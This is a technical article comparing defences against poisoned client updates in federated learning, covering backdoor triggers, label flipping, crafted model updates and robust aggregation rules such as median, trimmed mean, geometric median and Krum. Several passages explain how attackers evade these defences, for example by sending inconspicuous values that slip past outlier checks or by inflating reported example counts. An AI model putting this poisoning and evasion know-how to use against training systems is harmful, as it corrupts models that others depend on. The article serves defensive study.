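# Defending federated learning against poisoned updates without a central test set: robust aggregation, activation analysis and autoencoder detection compared

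## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the missing test set

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks, and a central server coordinates them. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back only the result. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists among the method's users Google, for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard; WeBank, a Chinese bank, for credit risk; and a project of more than ten drug companies.

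Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot check what a client trained on. A malicious client can return a poisoned update to harm the shared model. The server often has no trusted examples on which to test updates before accepting them. Three families of defence are designed to work without such examples. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme updates cannot move far. Activation-based detectors feed inputs such as random noise to each client's model and measure how its neurons respond. Autoencoder-based detectors use a second network, trained to reproduce normal data, and flag whatever it reproduces poorly as suspect. Some detectors combine activations with an autoencoder.

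### One round of training

A neural network is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers, its parameters. The server keeps the current list, the global model, and changes it in rounds:

1. The server picks some clients and sends them the global model $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples by gradient descent, which means many small changes to the parameters that lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are.
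3. The client returns its trained parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, or the difference between them and $w_t$. Either one counts as the client update.
4. The server averages the updates into a new global model.

The standard rule for the last step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It weights each client by its share of the $n$ training examples that the round's clients hold between them:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

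A client with 600 examples counts twice as much in the average as one with 300. Averaging parameters makes sense only because every client starts the round from the same global model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the result was poor. When the two networks started from the same parameters, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network.

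Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data are updating a single parameter. Four honest clients propose to change it by 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, which averages to 1.0. If the fifth sends −9, the average of all five is −1, so the parameter moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The fifth client can make the average equal any value $T$ by sending $5T - 4$. Choosing different fixed weights does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule that combines the updates linearly tolerates even one Byzantine client, meaning one that may send anything.

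### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, a malicious client trains as instructed but on corrupted examples, while in model poisoning it alters the update itself. Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom because the client can send any update, including those that corrupted data would produce. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) compares the two on a digit classifier with plain averaging and 20 of 100 clients compromised. Poisoned data raised the test error from 0.10 to at most 0.15, while crafted updates raised it to 0.54, or to 0.69 when the attacker had full knowledge of the honest clients. Many backdoor attacks combine both methods by poisoning the data and then enlarging the resulting update so that averaging does not dilute it.

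An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, while a targeted attack changes its predictions on inputs or classes the attacker chooses. Data poisoning can serve either aim, and *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) divides it into three forms. Sample poisoning perturbs some of the training inputs without changing their labels. Label flipping changes the labels but not the inputs. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that assign random labels, a single chosen label, or the mirror-image label, so that among ten digits a 0 becomes a 9 and a 1 becomes an 8. In a backdoor attack, the third form, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, to some training images and gives them the label it wants the model to predict. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of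 a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, so researchers report the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls this backdoor accuracy and counts only inputs whose true label is different from the attacker's. Without that restriction, a clean model would score about 10 percent on ten equally common classes just by labelling inputs correctly. In one of the digit experiments by Cao and colleagues, a backdoor attack on FedAvg reached a success rate of 1.00 while the test error was 0.02, slightly lower than the 0.04 without any attack, so the error alone gave no sign of the backdoor. Experimenters can compute the success rate because they have test inputs and know the trigger, but the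 operator has neither.

### Honest clients that differ

Honest updates differ from one another too. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same source, which is roughly what clients would have if one big dataset were shuffled and divided among them. Real client data are non-IID because, for example, one phone owner photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. In *FL-CLEANER*, Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) distinguish four ways client data can differ: the mix of classes, how the same class looks, quality and amount. These differences make poisoning harder to spot, because a defence that looks for unusual updates will also flag honest clients with unusual data.

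To simulate such differences on a public dataset, researchers often draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of shares that add up to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) uses the form $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the class mix of the whole population and a smaller α makes clients differ more. Every client's mix approaches $p$ as α grows without limit, and approaches a single class as α shrinks towards zero.

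Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) draws from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and treats α = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. For ten equally common classes, that setting equals α = 5 in the 2019 form. With these ten classes, the probability that two random examples from one client share a class is 0.10 when all clients are alike, about 0.25 at α = 0.5 in the 2026 form, and about 0.70 at α = 0.5 in the 2019 form.

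Other experiments divide the data among clients without a Dirichlet split. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) sorted handwritten digits by label and gave most clients examples of only two different digits. They also used FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, and treated each of its 3,500 writers as a client, so the differences between clients came from real differences between writers.

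### Why the server has no test set, and what it could do with one

The server lacks a representative test set for the same reasons that people use federated learning. McMahan and colleagues proposed it for data too private or too large to upload, and for tasks where easily available substitutes are a poor match. For example, people write chat messages differently from Wikipedia articles, and the photos on a phone are unlike those on Flickr. Client data also change as users add and delete things, so a test set that fits at the start of training may not fit later, and the server cannot easily tell. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a server that never sees the clients' data cannot know their distribution well enough to match it.

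Cao and colleagues are more hopeful, because their method needs only about 100 clean examples. They point out that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a set, and that a company can pay people to label digits. This is convincing for digits, but it is harder to see how it would work for medical scans from thirty hospitals with different machines.

If the server does have some trusted examples, it can use them for loss-based rejection, a defense from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. For each client, the server computes the global model with and without that client's update and measures the loss of both versions on the trusted examples. The difference is the client's loss impact. The server then drops the $c$ clients with the largest impact, where $c$ is an upper bound on the number of attackers that it must know in advance.

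Loss-based rejection gave mixed results with 100 trusted examples and 20 percent of clients malicious. The trimmed mean discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging. Under an attack built for that rule, adding loss-based rejection reduced the test error from 0.23 to 0.12, the level without any attack. Krum adopts the single update closest to its neighbours. Under the attack built for Krum, the error was still 0.58 with loss-based rejection, against 0.14 without an attack. When the median was used against the Krum attack, adding loss-based rejection raised the error slightly, from 0.17 to 0.20. According to the paper, such cases may occur because the defence rejects honest clients.

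FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses trusted examples differently. The server trains on its own small root dataset in every round, just as a client would, and obtains a reference update $g_0$. Each client update $g_i$ then gets a trust score, the cosine of the angle between it and $g_0$, with negative values set to zero:

$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

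The server rescales every client update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores. Suppose the reference $g_0$ is (3, 4) and three clients send (6, 8), (4, 3) and (−30, −40), which score 1, 0.96 and 0. The first update shrinks to (3, 4), and the second already has the right length. The third, hostile update has zero weight, so neither its direction nor its size affects the average, which is about (3.5, 3.5).

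On six datasets, FLTrust kept the error under untargeted attacks within 0.04 of FedAvg's error without attacks. However, FLTrust depends on its root dataset. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of that dataset from one class and recorded the test error on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. The adaptive attack in the table was designed with knowledge of FLTrust.

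| Share of root data from one class | 0.1 (balanced) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.5, no attack | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| MNIST-0.5, adaptive attack | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

At a share of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, the defence produced a model with an error of 0.90 even with no attacker present, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A moderately lopsided root dataset does little harm, so the case for doing without one depends on how unrepresentative the server's examples are likely to be, which the server has trouble judging.

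Even a well-matched test set can miss a backdoored model, because the test data do not contain the trigger. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) notes that a careful attacker can make a malicious model perform as well as honest ones on validation data.

### What "no central test set" can mean

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, sort defences by whether the server has no knowledge of the clients' data or holds a small auxiliary dataset. For choosing a defence that division is too coarse. A finer scale starts with defences that need nothing and works down to those that need real examples:

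- No inputs at all. The server compares the updates with one another, or with earlier ones. The median and the trimmed mean belong here.
- Random noise. The server runs each client's model on meaningless inputs and studies its internal responses, as FedNIA does. Noise costs nothing and cannot go out of date.
- Generated data. The server manufactures examples. In SafeFL, the method of Dou and colleagues, it works backwards from the global models of the opening rounds to a synthetic dataset on which training would follow a similar path. In FedGuard, which Ben Ghali and colleagues describe, every client trains a small generator on its own data and sends it to the server. That burdens the clients and may leak information about their data. *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (2024) lists a defence that reconstructs training data from the updates themselves.
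- Public or auxiliary data. The server holds real examples from somewhere else, or a few from the task itself. FLTrust and loss-based rejection belong here.
- Validation by clients. The test data are real and current, and they stay where they are, because the clients do the testing.

A server without a test set can ask clients to validate models, but it must then combine votes from the same untrusted clients that send the updates. In *BaFFLe* (2020), clients check the new global model on their private data and vote on it, which allows malicious voters to reject a clean model or approve a poisoned one. *CrowdGuard* (2022) runs the checks inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that guarantee which code is running, but a client can still give the enclave manipulated data. Validation by clients can also compromise privacy. Kabir and colleagues point out that sending one client's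 model to another for testing exposes it to attacks that reconstruct training data, so they blend several updates together first. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) notes that the clients must be able to check one another without collusion.

Several methods described as data-free rank lower on this scale than they seem to, or need something the scale leaves out. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) says it needs no clean auxiliary data, but it relies on trusted rounds instead, learning what honest updates look like during opening rounds that it assumes are free of attacks. The first autoencoder detector for federated learning, from *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), trains on client weights that the server collected before detection began, so its performance depends on how clean those weights were. SafeFL aims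 to identify attackers from their updates alone, but the global models behind its synthetic data are sound only if the largest cluster of early updates is honest. FL-CLEANER calls a large server-side training set unrealistic, but gives its own server a sample of the test set. None of these assumptions is absurd, but an operator should still check what any defence assumes to be clean or honest before detection begins.

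### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

Several of these detectors rely on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. An encoder compresses the input $x$ to a short code, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\tilde{x}$ from the code. The reconstruction error is the distance between them, usually squared:

$$\mathrm{Err}(x) = \lVert x - \tilde{x}\rVert^2$$

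An autoencoder's code is too short to hold every detail of its input, so training makes the network rely on regularities that its examples share. It distorts inputs that lack those regularities when it reconstructs them.

Consider an autoencoder trained on the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), where the second number is always twice the first. If it must compress each pair into one number, the best encoder computes $z = (x_1 + 2x_2)/5$, and the decoder returns $(z, 2z)$. The pair (2, 4) gives $z = 2$ and is reconstructed exactly. A slightly irregular pair, (2, 4.5), comes back as (2.2, 4.4), with a squared error of 0.05. The sign-flipped pair (2, −4) comes back as (−1.2, −2.4), with a squared error of 12.8. Any threshold between 0.05 and 12.8 separates the sign-flipped pair from the other two.

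The same toy autoencoder can also miss an unusual input. The pair (20, 40) is far larger than any training example, but its error is 0 because it fits the pattern perfectly. Real autoencoders are not linear and may rebuild such an input badly, but the score still measures how unfamiliar an update is, not how harmful, so it can flag a harmless update or miss a harmful one. In federated learning, the input $x$ can be a sample of a client's parameters, as in the two papers by Li and colleagues, or the activations (the outputs of a model's neurons) that a client's model produces on chosen inputs, as in FL-CLEANER and FedNIA.

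### Bounding influence or excluding clients

A robust aggregation rule limits how far any minority of updates can move the result, without identifying which clients are malicious. A detector flags particular clients as malicious, removes their updates, and usually passes the rest to FedAvg. Dou and colleagues call the two approaches prevention and detection, and object that prevention leaves attackers in the system with some influence. Li and colleagues (2020) make a similar point with a linear model, in which the expected distortion is proportional to malicious clients' share of the total weight, so excluding them all brings it to zero. Detection also has practical benefits, such as making it possible to withhold payment from attackers or deny them further copies of the model.

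In the earlier example with five clients, the honest values are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, so the median stays between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever the fifth client sends. The attacker can therefore shift the result by at most 0.1 from the honest average of 1.0. A detector that removes only the attacker's −9 recovers 1.0 exactly. If it also removes the honest client at 1.3, the average falls to 0.9, which is no better than the median, and the round loses anything the model could have learned only from that client's data. If it removes the client at 1.3 and keeps the attacker, the average is about −1.6, which is worse than the −1.0 it would be with no defence.

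## What to check before choosing a defence

In the five-client example, both the median and the detector need the five separate values. Some servers receive only the total, so they can run neither defence. An operator should therefore check what the server receives before asking how often the same clients return and how many could plausibly be hostile.

### Can the server see individual updates?

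The server, too, can reconstruct training data from the updates it receives, as Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues point out in *RoFL* (2021). Secure aggregation prevents this by giving the server only the sum of the updates. In *Armadillo* (2025), Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo credit Bonawitz and colleagues with the first such protocol for federated learning, in 2017.

That protocol uses masks that cancel out. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the updates 2, 3 and 7. A and B share 40, A and C share 15, and B and C share 60. A sends 2 + 40 + 15 = 57, B sends 3 − 40 + 60 = 23, and C sends 7 − 15 − 60 = −68. The three messages add up to 12, the true total. In practice, as *DisAgg* (2026) explains, clients first round their updates to whole numbers, and the arithmetic is modulo a large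 number.

FedAvg needs only the total. The median of the three messages, however, is 23, which is unrelated to the true median of 3. A trimmed mean has to sort the real values, and Krum has to measure distances between them. Detectors have the same problem because they score each client separately. Checks on the finished global model, such as the client votes in BaFFLe, still work, but they can only accept or reject the whole round.

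Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, described combining privacy with protection against poisoning as an open problem. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) still describes it as unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation. Workarounds exist, but each involves a trade-off.

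### Defending a hidden sum

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, compute a robust statistic using only secure averages. Their statistic is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the updates. The server sends out a current estimate $z$, and client $k$ computes a weight for its own update $w_k$:

$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\max(\nu,\ \lVert z - w_k\rVert)}$$

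Here $\alpha_k$ is the client's usual weight and $\nu$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The secure average of the updates under these weights becomes the next $z$. Three passes were enough in the experiments, and they require three times the communication of FedAvg. In the five-client example, three passes starting from the plain average of −1 give 0.40, 0.78 and 0.81, while the average of the honest clients' updates is 1.0.

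The weakness is that each client computes its own weight. In the first pass, the hostile client should report a weight of 0.125 (leaving out the common factor $\alpha_k$). If it reports 10 instead, the estimate becomes −7.3. Pillutla and colleagues therefore assume that even clients with corrupted updates carry out the aggregation steps correctly, and state that no method built from secure averages alone can be robust without this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a phone with bad data or faulty hardware, but much less so for an attacker who has rewritten the client's software and could presumably change the weighting step too.

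Another approach keeps the average but limits the size of each hidden update. The client sends a commitment to its update, which hides the update and prevents the client from changing it later. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update's norm (its length as a vector) is within a limit and reveals nothing else. With a limit of 1.5, the worst the fifth client could send is −1.5, which would make the average 0.5. This is closer to the honest average than −1 is, but not as close as the median.

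These proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update with 262,000 parameters, Lycklama and colleagues measured 157 seconds of extra computation on a strong client machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one. The upload grew to 75 megabytes, 72 times its plain size. The proofs require less computation if the limit applies to each parameter separately, because the server can then check a random sample of parameters that it picks after the client has committed to its update. If at least 0.5 percent of the parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 will miss them all less than once in 100 million attempts. This sampling reduced the client's time from 154 seconds to 9.

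Newer systems are faster but handle only small models. In RoFL, a cheating client can force the server to abandon the round, whereas Armadillo excludes that client and still delivers the sum. With 1,000 simulated clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds per aggregation, while its closest competitor took at least 203. Those times are for updates of up to about 16,000 parameters, fewer than the 19,000 in the small digit classifier that Lycklama and colleagues used. Ma and colleagues put large language models out of scope. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients rescale their updates to a standard length and prove that they did, but it also requires a commitment for every parameter.

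A norm limit can stop a client from planting a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update. In one of the digit experiments in RoFL, one client out of 30 did this with a 30-fold enlargement. A limit prevented it under every adaptive attack that Lycklama and colleagues tried. The limit was much less effective against backdoors aimed at rare inputs, such as a 7 written in the European style, because few honest updates counteract them.

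The most general workaround is to run the defence using cryptography, usually by splitting each update between two or more servers so that no single server can read it. In *SLVR* (2025), the parties jointly compute a limit on update norms from the median norm and test each hidden update's accuracy on clients' validation data. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), one server holds the masked updates while another supplies a weight for each client and the weighted sum of the masks.

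Such two-server schemes protect privacy only if the servers do not collude. Ma and colleagues object that an organisation running both servers can rarely guarantee this. Lycklama and colleagues heard from industry that organisations had struggled to deploy these schemes even with an outside non-profit running the second server.

Some designs compromise by revealing partial sums. *Giskard* (2026) describes one, SHARE, that securely averages random clusters of clients and then applies a robust rule to the cluster averages, which the server can see. The server learns more than it would from a single total, and one attacker can corrupt a whole cluster's average. If 20 percent of clients are malicious, 67 percent of clusters of five contain at least one of them, so a median over the clusters no longer has an honest majority. If 5 percent of clients are malicious, the figure is 23 percent.

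An operator with one server and secure aggregation can use only a norm limit, if the model is small, or repeated averaging, if the client software can be trusted. Using a median or a detector usually requires giving the server access to individual updates, and the operator should tell clients when this is the case.

### Do the same clients return?

Cross-silo training has up to about 100 clients, which are organisations such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. Cross-device training has thousands to billions of clients, which are devices such as phones, and the server picks a small fraction of them each round. Khan and colleagues found that only 24 percent of the 50 defence papers they surveyed tested the cross-device setting.

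The difference matters for any defence that keeps a history of each client. Khan and colleagues ran a cross-device experiment on StackOverflow, a dataset of programming forum posts in which each of 342,477 users is a client. Training took 1,500 rounds with 50 clients each, so there were 75,000 places to fill. If the server picks clients at random, about 80 percent never take part, and only about 2 percent take part more than once.

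FLDetector compares each client's update with a prediction from its earlier ones, but nearly all of these clients would have no earlier updates. FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model from stored updates, has the same problem. Khan and colleagues judged both incompatible with cross-device training. Storage is a burden even in small systems. The same researchers needed about 200 gigabytes to save every update from one slow digit-recognition run.

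An autoencoder trained on earlier updates from many clients can score a new client, provided that the new client's honest updates resemble theirs. Excluding a client is less useful in cross-device training, because a banned phone would probably not have come back anyway. In cross-silo training, by contrast, every client has a full history, but a round may contain only ten updates to compare.

### What attacker share is plausible?

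Researchers often test defences with 20 percent of clients malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such shares are unrealistic for large production systems. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent would control about 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy devices at roughly 25 dollars each, rent a network of hijacked ones or compromise a popular app. They would then have to evade anti-malware services and keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

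Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that attackers can in practice control at most about 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) also argues that high shares of malicious clients are unrealistic.

The StackOverflow experiment supports this view. When 20 percent of roughly 300,000 clients were malicious, or about 60,000 devices, an untargeted attack badly damaged a language model trained with plain averaging. The damage decreased as the malicious share fell. Khan and colleagues describe plain averaging as unaffected below 5 percent, but they also put the attack's impact at zero below 2 percent. The lower figure is safer for planning.

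Small attacker shares did more damage on other datasets. With plain averaging and only 0.01 percent of clients sending crafted updates, Shejwalkar and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 83.4 to 73.4 percent on FEMNIST and from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on CIFAR-10. They call this highly robust, but many operators would not accept a loss of ten points. The StackOverflow study also used a different attack, and its result shows only that this attack failed at low shares. A stronger one might succeed, because plain averaging does not limit one client's influence. Both studies measured only untargeted attacks. The single-client backdoor in RoFL is a reason not to treat a tiny attacker share as harmless when updates have no norm limit.

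The cost argument weakens further if an attacker can enrol fake clients instead of hijacking real ones. *MPAF* (2022) and *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) point out that one computer can emulate many phones cheaply. An attacker would need 75,000 fakes to make up 20 percent of all clients in a system with 300,000 genuine ones. That many real phones would cost about 1.9 million dollars, but emulated ones would cost far less.

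Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks fake accounts, and say that operators who cannot do so should fix this before deploying federated learning. *XFED* (2026) also says that verifying clients can limit fake ones. A 0.01 percent ceiling on malicious clients is therefore only as credible as the checks at enrolment, and an operator who lets anyone join has little basis for assuming it.

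In a small consortium, one member is a large share of the group, 20 percent if there are five hospitals and 10 percent if there are ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning ineffective in this setting, and they consider model poisoning unlikely because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. That is a good reason to expect no attacker, but a single compromised member would still be a large share, so a consortium should plan for one or two bad members rather than for a percentage.

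### How many attackers land in one round?

A defence has to cope with the malicious clients in the current round, and random sampling makes that number vary. *FedLNS* (2026) models a similar problem with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For a large population the binomial distribution is almost identical. If a fraction $p$ of all clients is malicious and the server picks $n$, the chance of at least $m$ malicious clients is

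$$P(X \ge m) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table uses $p = 0.2$ and counts a majority as at least 6 of 10 or 26 of 50.

| Clients per round | Average number malicious | Chance of a malicious majority | Expected majorities in 1,500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.64% (1 in 157) | 9.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.00005% (1 in 2 million) | 0.0007 |

With 10 clients per round, attackers would outnumber honest clients in about ten rounds of a run as long as the StackOverflow experiment. A tie is also dangerous, because the median of ten values is the mean of the middle two, and five attackers can control one of those. At least five of the 10 clients are malicious in 3.3 percent of rounds.

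The same calculation affects rules that need an upper bound on the number of attackers, such as the trimmed mean. The average number of attackers is too low a bound, because more than 2 of 10 clients are malicious in 32 percent of rounds, and more than 10 of 50 in 42 percent. For attackers to exceed the bound in fewer than 1 percent of rounds, it must be 17 for rounds of 50 and 5 for rounds of 10. But with 10 clients, a trimmed mean that discards five values from each end leaves nothing to average. Larger rounds are therefore a useful protection in themselves. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that the number of clients per round made no difference to robustness, but they sampled 25 to 50 clients from populations with at most 1 percent malicious clients, where a malicious majority in a round almost never occurs.

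A malicious majority is slightly less likely when the client population is small. Drawing 10 clients from 100, of whom 20 are malicious, gives a malicious majority 0.39 percent of the time, and drawing 50 can never give one. All these figures assume that malicious clients are no more likely than others to be picked, but emulated phones that are always online may well be picked more often than real ones.

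### A threat model to fill in

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) states its assumptions as the fractions of clients that are corrupt, that are available and that are likely to drop out. The form below states assumptions about poisoning in a similar way.

The choice of defence depends on whether the server sees each update or only the sum, whether it holds public data, trusted examples or no data, and what it relies on being clean before the defence starts. It also depends on how many clients there are and whether the server picks them at random or by availability. If the server picks n of N clients in each of T rounds, a client takes part nT/N times on average. Any assumed limit on the number of malicious clients needs a reason, such as the cost of a device, checks at enrolment or contracts. An estimate of how often a round will include more than m malicious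 clients is also needed, with m specified. The remaining checks are whether a malicious client can send any update or only corrupt its own data, whether it knows the defence, and whether it aims to lower accuracy or plant a backdoor.

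## Replacing the average: median, trimmed mean and related rules

If the server has access to individual updates, the operator can replace the average with a more robust rule. These rules differ in how many attackers they tolerate, whether the operator must specify that number in advance, and how much server computation they need. Below, $n$ is the number of clients in a round, $f$ is the number of those that are malicious, $\delta = f/n$ is the attacker share, and $d$ is the number of model parameters.

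### The median and the trimmed mean

Both rules handle each parameter, or coordinate, separately. The server sorts the $n$ values that the clients sent for that parameter. The coordinate-wise median is the middle value, or the mean of the middle two if $n$ is even. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest $\beta n$ values and the smallest $\beta n$ and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{TM}_\beta(x_1, \dots, x_n)_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

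Here $U_j$ is the set of values that remain for parameter $j$ after trimming, and the trimming fraction $\beta$ is at least 0 and below one half. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) worked out the theory of both rules for machine learning with malicious participants.

Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and two attackers each send −10. The average of all seven is about −2.14. The sorted list is −10, −10, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, so the median is 0.9. Trimming two values from each end leaves 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and their mean is also 0.9.

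The attackers cannot push either result below 0.9, because once both of their values are below the honest ones, lowering them further does not change which values stay in the middle. If they submit high values instead, neither result can rise above 1.1. Both rules therefore keep the result within 0.1 of the honest average of 1.0.

The attackers can reach this cap with inconspicuous values. If they send 0.79 instead of −10, the median and the trimmed mean are still 0.9. A value of 0.79 is only 0.01 below the lowest honest one, while the honest values are 0.1 apart, so a search for outliers would find nothing. The plain average here is 0.94, closer to the truth than either robust rule. The advantage of the robust rules is that they cap the error, but the cap applies to one round and one parameter, and the attackers can push in the same direction in every round and on every parameter.

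The two rules count each client equally, so they ignore FedAvg's weighting by amount of data. They work equally well whether clients send trained parameters or changes from the global model, because subtracting the global model from every client's parameters shifts the result by the same amount.

### How much to trim

The fraction trimmed from each end must be at least as large as the share of attackers. In the example, trimming only one value from each end removes one −10 and the 1.2, but the other −10 stays and pulls the average down to −1.24. If the attackers send −1,000 instead, the average drops to about −199, so a single untrimmed attacker can shift it without limit.

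Trimming too much does far less harm than trimming too little. The error bound of Yin and colleagues grows in proportion to $\beta$, so an unnecessarily large value weakens the guarantee but does not void it. With an odd number of clients, the heaviest possible trimming leaves only the median. If the honest values are normally distributed and there are many clients, the median is about as noisy as an average over 64 percent as many clients. Trimming more is therefore the safer choice for an operator who is unsure.

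For rounds of 50 clients drawn from a large population with 20 percent malicious, the earlier calculation gave a bound of 17 attackers. Trimming 17 values from each end requires $\beta = 0.34$ and keeps only 16 of the 50 values for each parameter. Rounding matters in small rounds. With seven clients, $\beta = 0.28$ gives 1.96 values to trim from each end, and rounding down to one would leave the second attacker's value in the average.

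The median needs no such setting, which makes it the safer choice when the operator has little idea how many attackers to expect.

### The geometric median

The geometric median, which appeared earlier as a way to defend a hidden sum, treats each update as a single point instead of splitting it into parameters:

$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{k} \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert$$

Here $w_k$ is client $k$'s update and $\alpha_k$ is its share of the training data. Pillutla and colleagues call their method RFA, for robust federated aggregation. A server that sees the updates can run the passes itself, so it doesn't have to trust the clients to compute their own weights.

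With a single parameter and equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example gives 0.9 again. With several parameters, it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which discards what all three learned. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average.

RFA needs no estimate of the number of attackers, but it tolerates corruption only up to half of the total weight, rather than half of the clients. If the server relies on the example counts that clients report, an attacker can gain weight by exaggerating its count. Equal weights, or a cap on any one client's weight, would prevent this.

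Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA and FedAvg with some clients training on corrupted data, such as photographic negatives of handwritten characters. RFA was more robust than FedAvg for a linear model and about as robust for two neural networks. When corrupted clients instead sent updates designed to reverse the average, FedAvg diverged in all but one of the settings, while RFA still converged.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

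Krum uses one client's update, chosen for being close to many others. Blanchard and colleagues first ruled out two simpler ideas. One was to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers can defeat this if one sends an extreme update that drags the average of all updates away and the other submits that average as its own update. The other idea was to find the $n - f$ updates that lie closest together. This is more robust, but with 50 clients and 10 attackers the server would have to examine about 10 billion subsets.

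Krum instead gives each update $x_i$ a score based only on its near neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

The set $N_i$ holds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to $x_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score. For 50 clients, the server must compute 1,225 distances, and the work grows with the square of the number of clients. The operator must specify $f$, and the rule requires $2f + 2 < n$.

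In the example, $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, so each score uses three neighbours. When the attackers send −10, their scores are above 200, while the honest clients at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest at 0.06. When the attackers send 0.79, the honest client at 0.8 has the lowest score because both attackers are so close to it. Krum then returns 0.8, which is twice as far from the honest average as the median is.

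Adopting a single update also wastes the other clients' work. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest permitted $m$ as $n - f - 2$, which is three in the example. When the attackers send −10, Multi-Krum averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and recovers 1.0. When they send 0.79, it averages 0.8 with both attackers' values and returns about 0.79. Krum's score favours updates that are close to others, which helps attackers who send similar values.

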